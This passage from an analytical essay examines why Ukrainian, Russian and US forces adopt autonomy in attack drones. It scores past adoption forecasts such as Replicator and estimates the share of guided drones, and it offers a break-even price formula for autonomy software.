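The Phalanx is the clearest support for the reaction-time version of the speed thesis because its crew is short of time. The operators are aboard the ship they are defending, so there is no long radio link for an enemy to cut, and a destroyer has hundreds of sailors, enough to staff the gun.

Jet-powered drones bring the same pressure to a war in which jamming had driven most of the automation. Software that launched interceptors sooner would help whether or not anyone was jamming them. This is a reason to automate, but it isn't yet evidence that automation works against jets, because conventional defences have probably accounted for most of the improvement so far.

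### When motives overlap

CSIS's 2025 study lists four reasons for terminal guidance together: FPV drones are hard to fly, the enemy jams them, hills and buildings block their signals, and moving targets are hard to hit when the video arrives late. A buyer with all four problems can't easily say which one justified the purchase. The founding texts mix their arguments too. In the hyperwar interview, Husain also made a labour argument, saying that algorithms would not tire or need the costly training that human pilots do.

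Units can also buy the same module for different reasons. A new pilot mostly needs help with steering, while a skilled one mostly needs protection from jamming. A ministry that buys for both can therefore truthfully give several reasons.

A better test would compare units that differ in only one respect, such as equally skilled crews in sectors with light and heavy jamming. If both groups fitted guidance at the same rate, jamming could not be the main reason for fitting it. Ukrainian units probably hold the necessary records, but no published data allows this comparison.

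Rules complicate comparisons between countries. Ukraine's defence ministry forbids fully autonomous operation. UNITED24 Media reports a claim by drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy that ten quadcopters flew near Bakhmut about two years earlier with no link to an operator and hit about two Russian soldiers and a truck. CSIS says Russia developed its V2U, which selects its own targets, without Western ethical or regulatory limits.

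Russia complicates the argument that a shortage of pilots drives autonomy, because it has more people than Ukraine but seems to have gone further in automating target selection. Different rules could explain that even if Ukraine has the greater need. Russia is also recruiting heavily, and the Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War* reports plans for an unmanned force of 165,000 people.

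### How scarce are pilots?

There is evidence of a pilot shortage in Ukraine, but the shortage is hard to quantify. Brovdi's branch planned to grow from 15,000 to 30,000 people and was recruiting even wounded soldiers and those absent without leave, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine’s Drone Forces Will Be Double-Trouble for Russia*. Those totals include mechanics and support staff. Doubling a successful branch would also create thousands of vacancies even if every existing drone had a pilot.

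A June headline from Radio Svoboda helps explain the expansion. It credits the Unmanned Systems Forces with 35 percent of the targets hit by Ukraine's military, using 2.5 percent of its personnel. That is about 21 times as many hits per person as the rest of the forces. The comparison favors the drone units because the other forces include trench infantry and medics, who may hit nothing.

About a third of those who completed recruitment in January and February 2026 chose drone jobs, according to RazomUA's *A Third of Recruits Opt for Drones*. At Kyiv's Killhouse academy, around 20 percent of civilian students joined the military after their course (The Irish Times' *Ukrainians and foreigners train for drone warfare at Kyiv’s Killhouse academy* (2025)). These figures suggest that training places or experienced instructors may be as scarce as willing recruits.

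The defence ministry counted more than 5,000 drone operators trained in 2025, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine trained 5,000 drone operators in 2025* (2026). Militarnyi's *More than 5,000 UAV Operators Trained for Ukrainian Defense Forces* links the figure to public and private schools, eight of which were officially certified. The count may therefore leave out operators who learned in their units. By spring 2026 most new pilots went to a flight school first, but some still learned on the job (Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?*).

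*Teaching Humans in the Loop* (Matlack and Gill, 2026) projects that Ukraine will make seven million drones in 2026, or about 19,200 a day. If each drone flies once and each pilot flies five to ten sorties a day, Ukraine would need 1,900 to 3,800 pilots on duty daily. With a third of its pilots on duty at any time, it would need 5,800 to 11,500 in all. The 5,000 trained in 2025 would fill 43 to 87 percent of those posts, so the shortage could be severe or mild depending on the assumptions. This rough estimate leaves out pilots who already served, losses, and reusable drones that fly many times.

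Major Yurii Fedorenko, who commands Ukraine's Achilles drone regiment, says that a pilot trains for four months and improves with every sortie. Learning the guided mode takes a day at most, but it does not replace that training.

Better training is an alternative to terminal guidance. Matlack and Gill cite an estimate that up to 80 percent of a mission's success depends on the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability, and they want European countries to build large training systems. Suppose extra training and a $100 module would raise a pilot's hit rate by the same amount. For a pilot who flies 500 sorties, the modules would cost $50,000, so training is the better buy if it costs less than that. If the pilot flies only 100 sorties, the threshold falls to $10,000. Guidance also works as soon as it arrives, and it keeps helping after the link fails.

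Adding autonomy can make drones too expensive to treat as expendable, according to an opinion article in The Washington Times (2026). Terminal guidance has been cheap enough to avoid this, but freeing a pilot for most of the flight requires more capable navigation software and sensors, which may cost too much.

Some Ukrainian units are already trying to give each pilot more drones. Lazar's Group has one operator control five bombers to save manpower, according to Euromaidan Press's *One pilot, five bombers*. This practice is better evidence for the labour thesis than terminal guidance is, because running several drones does not by itself help against jamming.

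Having one pilot control five bombers reduces the total crew by less than five to one. If each bomber needs a pilot and two other crew members, five bombers take 15 people, and removing four pilots leaves 11, a saving of 27 percent. With five other crew members per bomber, the saving is 13 percent. If all five bombers share three support staff, the total falls from eight people to four. The labour the software saves therefore depends largely on how many people still have to prepare the drones on the ground.

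## Forecasting how militaries adopt AI

A planner may know which problem autonomy solves without knowing how quickly an army will buy it. Officials, researchers and manufacturers have been making predictions about the pace of adoption since 2023, and several can now be checked. None included a probability, so the verdicts in this table are simple judgements of what had happened by the date given.

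| Who and when | Forecast | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, August 2023 | "Multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems in service | August 2025 | Missed, on published evidence |
| Chinese commentators, after August 2023 | The Pentagon's plan is "a fantasy" | No date | Right about the deadline only |
| Ukrainian official, July 2024 | AI-guided FPV drones will hit about 80% of the time | No date | Unproven |
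| CSIS researcher, March 2025 | Ukraine wants AI guidance on at least half the drones it buys that year | End of 2025 | Goal missed |
| Guidance manufacturer, September 2025 | Most front-line drones will have such guidance | March–June 2026 | Probably missed |
| Two US soldiers, April 2026 | Push-button interception of drones is unrealistic | No date | Mostly wrong within two months |

### Forecasts about Ukraine

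The official who predicted an 80 percent hit rate in 2024 did not say when crews would reach it or what would count as a hit. In October 2025, Kirichenko (2025) reported in the US Army War College's online journal that AI had already raised FPV accuracy from 30–50 percent to around 80 percent. The official had given the same figures, the first for ordinary crews and the second for future AI-guided drones. Kirichenko gives no unit, test or number of launches, so writers may have come to report the forecast as an achieved result.

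Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter, also reports a combat success rate of around 80 percent for The Fourth Law's guided drone, again without a count of strikes. The Nemesis brigade's pilot said roughly half of the first 20 strikes succeeded. If the true rate were 80 percent, a unit would do that badly in only about one of every 400 sets of 20 strikes. That is a strong reason to doubt that 80 percent was typical, though later versions of the software may be better.

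Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the 2025 CSIS study, estimated in March 2025 that the Ukrainian military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought that year, according to Breaking Defense. Ukraine had published no target, so this was her reading of its intentions. At the end of the year, drones under full human control still far outnumbered those with some autonomy.

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, made the boldest forecast. In a press release on 15 September 2025, he said he expected most front-line drones to have similar systems within six to nine months, or by mid-March to mid-June 2026 (Hubina, 2025, *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones*).

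Nobody has published a count of guided drones for June 2026, but the available evidence suggests the forecast was wrong. By September, 70 percent of the National Guard's drones used fibre-optic cables. A pilot whose link never fails has little need for terminal guidance, and if none of those drones carried a module, at most 30 percent of the Guard's drones could have had one. In late October, NPR reported that dozens of Ukrainian units used Azhnyuk's drone, which shows wide distribution but does not establish a majority.

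The forecast also required very fast growth. Interceptor drones doubled their share of Shahed kills in four months in early 2026, among the quickest changes on record in this war. At that pace, guided drones would have needed a 10.5 percent share in September 2025 to reach half of the total nine months later. Ukrainian companies were making about 375,000 FPV drones a month, so that share would be nearly 40,000 guided drones a month. NORDA Dynamics, a rival supplier, had delivered a little over 50,000 modules in total by January 2026.

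Azhnyuk, who sells guidance modules and so had reason to be optimistic, told NPR that AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective". But even a module that never missed could only raise a 10 percent hit rate tenfold. The remaining thousandfold gain would have to come from one person controlling a huge number of drones.

His company has been more cautious about whether AI will replace drone operators. A representative told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that AI would not do so in the next two to three years, though it would reduce their workload. That forecast extends to about 2028 and has been accurate so far.

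### Replicator

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy defence secretary, announced the Replicator initiative to help deter China. She said the Pentagon would field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems, cheap enough to lose, within 18 to 24 months. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024) gave the deadline as August 2025. Eight months before the deadline, a senior official at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that ran the project, said Replicator was "in good shape" to meet the goal, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Replicator 'on Track' to Field Thousands of Cheap Drones Within Months*.

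T.S. Allen, who directed the project until the summer of 2025, later said his team had delivered "hundreds of drones", with thousands more on contract, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) also cites a former official who put the number in the hundreds. The Pentagon keeps the exact number classified.

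Hicks and her former speechwriter have since written a history of the project, *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026). They "cannot say for sure" whether industry delivered enough by the deadline, and they write that Allen left in June. If "hundreds" means at most 999 and "multiple thousands" means at least 2,000, the Pentagon would have had to receive more systems in the last two months or so than in all the time before. That is unlikely, though possible, since factories often deliver most of an order near the end.

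*Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) gives a more favorable assessment, but the headline overstates Allen's view, which was that the goal was on track when he left. Others defend Replicator for changing how the Pentagon buys weapons (The Washington Times, 2025), which may be true but is not what was forecast.

Chinese commentators had called Replicator "wishful thinking" and "impossible to achieve". They were right to doubt that it would meet its deadline, but if they meant that nothing would come of it, they were wrong. In December 2025 the American commander in the Pacific said that the program was "very much alive" and that his forces were using it in exercises.

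Sceptics of Ukrainian technology have also forecast poorly. Bower and Martire dismissed push-button interception in April 2026, but MaXon's largely automated interceptor made its first combat kills in June.

### How many drones carry AI guidance

Estimates of adoption usually start with CSIS's finding that about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine contracted in 2024, or 0.5 percent, had AI guidance. Bondar told Breaking Defense that the true total might be much higher because she counted only drones that definitely had it. The Christian Science Monitor reported that NORDA had sold more than 15,000 units of its targeting software to drone manufacturers by November 2024. Manufacturers may not have installed every unit, but that one company's sales suggest that 10,000 is a minimum.

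No later figure counts the same thing.

| Period | Number | What it counts | Source | Rough share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10,000 | Drones with AI guidance, contracted by Ukraine | CSIS | 0.5% of contracted drones |
| By November 2024 | 15,000 | Software units one company sold to manufacturers | The Christian Science Monitor | 0.4% of a year's production capacity |
| By January 2026 | 50,000 | Modules one company had delivered in total | DroneXL | 1.1% of FPV drones made in 2025 |
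| November 2025 to June 2026 | "dozens" | One company's AI-assisted Shahed interceptions | New York Times | 1–3% of that company's kills |
| Three months of 2026 | 10,000 | Hornets used, most with automatic guidance | Janes | 0.6% of projected drone output |

The 1.1 percent figure for January 2026 leaves out every supplier except NORDA, including The Fourth Law. Even if ten rivals had each delivered as many modules as NORDA, the total would have been 550,000, or 12 percent of a year's FPV production. A few percent is a more plausible estimate for the end of 2025. The share has probably risen a good deal since, because The Fourth Law designed the TFL-1 to be produced in the hundreds of thousands a month, but the company has not published its output.

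The total number of drones is also uncertain. OSW (2025), a Polish think tank, puts it at about 2.2 million for 2024, while Ukraine said it could make 4 million a year. With 10,000 guided drones, the guided share is 0.25 to 0.5 percent, so the choice of total makes little difference to the conclusion.

Lists of what an army has in service can give the opposite impression. KSE Institute (2025), a Ukrainian research centre, describes drones with target recognition, strike coordination and "swarm intelligence" as already in the field, which would be true even if there were only one working unit. The Fourth Law itself says people overuse the word "swarm", often for basic coordination between drones.

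Drones without AI spread far faster than drones with it. By September 2026 they accounted for over 95 percent of battlefield strikes, according to former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, cited in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026). Fibre-optic drones also spread faster than AI modules. Those that Ukraine's procurement agency delivered in 2025 made up about 8 percent of that year's FPV output and outnumbered NORDA's total module deliveries by more than seven to one.

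### Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory

Michael Horowitz's 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* offers a general explanation of why some armies adopt new methods sooner than others. His adoption-capacity theory considers an innovation's financial intensity, which is how much money it takes, and an army's organisational capital, which is its ability to change how it trains, promotes and fights. Expensive innovations should favour rich states, while cheap but disruptive ones should favour flexible organisations, even poor ones.

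*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) compares AI to enabling technologies such as electricity or the combustion engine, rather than to a specific weapon. The theory therefore has to be applied to each use of AI separately. A module that steers a drone for its last 500 metres needs little money and less than a day of extra training. Letting software choose targets could require new rules, new duties for commanders and a new way of deciding who is responsible for mistakes.

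Cost does not explain why so few Ukrainian drones had guidance in 2024 and 2025. Putting a $50 to $100 module on all 4.5 million FPV drones Ukraine made in 2025 would have cost $225 million to $450 million, well under half of Replicator's budget. Kirichenko cites add-ons for as little as $25, which would lower the total to about $113 million.

OSW estimates that a brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month and needed around 2,500. A commander that short of drones might well prefer more drones to better ones, even though guided drones would score 60 percent more hits for the same budget if a $100 module doubled a 20 percent hit rate. Buyers who chose drones without the modules either doubted the gain or could not get modules that worked.

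They had reason to doubt it. Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the drone company Twist Robotics, told Kirichenko that poorly trained do-it-yourself kits flooded the front in 2024 and quickly failed. According to CSIS, it also took several weeks to a month to fit the ZIR module to a new type of drone.

Ukraine's organisations then changed quickly, as the theory would predict of a flexible force. The government let companies train their software on classified combat footage but not take the footage away, and flying schools added guided flight to their courses. Founders registered 183 new aerospace companies in 2024, up from 41 in 2022. CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* attributes much of the speed to the war, which forced Ukraine to adapt and let developers test in combat.

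The theory fits Russia less well. Its army is old, large and hierarchical, yet it has adopted drones quickly by relying on people outside it. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes how civilian engineers and volunteers build drones in garages, and the state pays to mass-produce the ones that work in combat. The Molniya attack drone began this way. Private drone schools update their courses faster than military schools do and let trainees report faults directly to engineers.

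In an exchange on H-Diplo, a scholarly forum, Horowitz's critics had already objected to his use of an organisation's age to measure flexibility when explaining which terrorist groups took up suicide bombing. They argued that size was a better measure. Neither measure would have predicted Russia's success. The theory can account for it if the volunteers count as part of Russia's organisational capital, but an analyst who decides this only after seeing the result could explain any outcome.

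Russian drone autonomy depends on foreign components as well as on money and flexibility. Companies headquartered in the United States made more than half of the 705 AI-related components that Bondar's sources identified in Russian drones, while Chinese companies made less than 9 percent. Better enforcement of export controls could therefore slow Russian autonomy even if the army wanted it and could pay for it.

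The theory fits the United States well. Replicator had about $1 billion and strong support from senior leaders, but Hicks's staff had earlier found more than 40 barriers to innovation inside the Pentagon. Congress did not settle the first year's funding until March 2024, about seven months into a project that was supposed to take at most 24 months.

The Pentagon has moved much faster in wartime. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, it bought tens of thousands of mine-resistant vehicles (MRAPs). The Marine Corps' former MRAP programme manager credited consistent support from the highest level and an almost unlimited budget. The vehicles also used proven technology. The Pentagon was no younger or more flexible then, so urgency must be part of the explanation.

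Replicator's successor, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, could help show whether organisation or a small budget was the main obstacle for Replicator. It may receive about $55 billion, 55 times Replicator's budget, according to *Top DAWG & SAWC*, a 2026 trade article. The main obstacle was organisation if that money produces only a few thousand more drones, but it was the budget if deliveries rise roughly in line with spending.

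### A simple forecasting procedure

Forecasters can use the break-even price to predict whether an army has good reason to buy a particular kind of autonomy, but they need to judge separately when it will buy.

1. Name the task, the drone and the theatre.
2. Estimate the hit rate without the software, from a unit's complete log if there is one.
3. Estimate the hit rate with it, treating a manufacturer's figure as the maximum.
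4. Calculate the break-even price and compare it with the software's actual price.
5. Do the same for the cheapest rival, such as a cable, a second radio link or better training.
6. Estimate the delay from the urgency of the need and the changes the army would have to make.

In a future war over islands in the western Pacific, targets could be hundreds of kilometres away. Cables are useless at that distance, so pilots would control one-way drones by satellite. Suppose each drone costs $50,000, and the link fails before impact on a share q of flights. A drone that loses its link misses unless it has software to finish the attack. Let r be the software's hit rate divided by the pilot's hit rate when the link works.

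If the pilot's hit rate is h, the drone hits h(1 − q) of the time without software and h(1 − q) + rhq with it. Putting these into the break-even formula gives

break-even price = c × r × q/(1 − q),

where c is the price of the drone. The pilot's hit rate cancels out. This helps a great deal, because it is the number that outsiders know least about. The table assumes that the software hits half as often as a pilot with a working link, so r is 0.5. The last column shows the same calculation for a $500 FPV drone.

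| Share of flights that lose the link | Break-even price, $50,000 drone | Break-even price, $500 drone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,300 | $13 |
| 10% | $2,800 | $28 |
| 30% | $10,700 | $107 |
| 50% | $25,000 | $250 |
| 80% | $100,000 | $1,000 |

If the enemy does little jamming and 5 percent of links fail, a $1,000 computer still pays for itself on the long-range drone, but a $100 module on the FPV drone does not unless it also helps unskilled pilots when the link is working. Militaries there would put the software on expensive drones first, and good FPV crews might go without it.

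The cheapest alternative to autonomy software on a long-range drone is a second satellite terminal. If the terminal restores control after half of all link failures, it is worth as much as the software, and the army should buy whichever costs less. That holds only if the two links fail independently. A second Starlink terminal would not have helped Russian forces when SpaceX cut them off in February 2026. Fedorenko, the Achilles commander, warned in September that Ukraine could lose the effectiveness of many strike crews unless it finds an alternative to Starlink, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*. An army that rents its satellite link therefore has more reason to buy the software than one with several networks of its own.

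If the software costs $5,000, it pays for itself once more than one link in six fails, and a planner facing a capable enemy would probably assume a failure rate above that. Most new American long-range drones would then be likely to carry such software. The number of drones needs a separate forecast. Replicator took almost two years to deliver hundreds, so even thousands would be a demanding target in peacetime.

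Forecasters often confuse the share of drones with autonomy and the number. All of the few hundred drones in the US Replicator program were supposed to be autonomous. Ukraine had at least 50,000 guidance modules by January 2026, on perhaps a few percent of its drones. The United States could claim to be ahead by share, and Ukraine by number.

In early 2025, the first five steps would have led to a forecast of faster adoption than Ukraine saw. Even under a modest version of the developers' claims, a module was worth several times its price, yet only a small share of drones had one by the end of the year. Unreliable early products, slow installation and buyers' doubts held adoption back, and the sixth step has to account for them. Azhnyuk's forecast seems to have been wrong for the same reason, because it assumed that a good price would lead to quick adoption.

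The procedure worked better for cables in 2025. At that year's prices it favoured them only where jamming was heavy, which is roughly where they spread. It would not have predicted the National Guard's 70 percent in September 2026, after fibre prices had risen severalfold.

### Indicators to watch

- **Hit rates from matched crews.** A published log of attempts with and without a module would do more to settle forecasts than any other data.
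- **Modules delivered per month.** Ukraine's procurement agency publishes totals for fibre-optic drones but not for guided ones. At the seven million drones a year that analysts projected for 2026, a majority would take about 290,000 modules a month.
- **The price of fibre.** A return to $4 a kilometre would make cables much more competitive with software at short range.
- **Drones per pilot.** If units regularly have one person control five or more attack drones, a shortage of pilots has become a stronger reason for autonomy.
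- **Wreckage without a radio.** A drone that has a computer but no means of contacting an operator must do the whole attack by itself.
- **The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.** CSIS argues that the definition should also cover software that combines sensor data and selects targets for other weapons. A broader definition could subject more systems to review and slow their adoption.
- **Deliveries from Replicator's successor.** Budgets are public sooner than deliveries, and members of Congress complained that they had trouble getting information about Replicator.

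### Limits of forecasting from Ukraine

Most of the evidence comes from one war with unusually heavy jamming, and equipment designed for one war can fail in the next. The American company Skydio designed its X2 reconnaissance drone around US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan faced little jamming. The drone used fixed frequencies and struggled against Russian jammers in 2022. According to CSIS, Skydio's staff made more than 30 trips to Ukraine before the company had a replacement that could cope with the jamming. An army could also make the opposite mistake and pay for protection against the level of jamming seen in Ukraine when its own enemy cannot jam that heavily.

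Both sides also adapt within months. Maria Berlinska, who heads the Ukrainian training project Victory Drones, wants engineers to forecast Russian developments six months to a year ahead. The technology at the front can change completely in that time. Such changes can affect forecasts of purchases less than forecasts of hit rates. If Russia found a way to halve the gain from a module, so that it raised the hit rate from 20 to 30 percent instead of 40, the module's break-even price on a $400 drone would fall from $400 to $200. Ukraine would still have good reason to buy it, but a forecast of a 40 percent hit rate would be wrong.

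Autonomous target selection is harder to forecast because it may not spread gradually. In March 2025 a CSIS study by Bondar found that true autonomy was "not yet present" on the battlefield. Thirteen months later Bondar concluded that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2Us found a powerful onboard computer but none of the parts an operator would need to control the drone. The drones also seemed to coordinate in groups by recognising markings painted on one another. A forecaster who extended the trend in guidance modules would have missed the V2U, because it did not depend on terminal guidance becoming common first.

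At the United Nations in September 2026, President Zelenskyy warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027. This forecast will be hard to score because it is ambiguous. If he meant drones that choose their own targets, the V2U was probably already doing that before he spoke. If he meant software that directs whole operations, nothing described in these sources comes close, although American headquarters already use AI to help find targets.

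The break-even formula doesn't cover target selection well either. It includes the pilot's time saved but not the civilians a drone might kill by mistake, or the political damage to a government that permitted it. A government could suddenly change its view of those risks if its enemy gained a clear advantage from fully autonomous attacks. Much of the necessary hardware is already at the front. In early 2025 the maker of ZIR, which recognises vehicles and infantry by itself, was working on drones that could search a chosen area and attack without contact with a pilot. Drones that carry such modules could go from marking targets to selecting them mostly through a software update.
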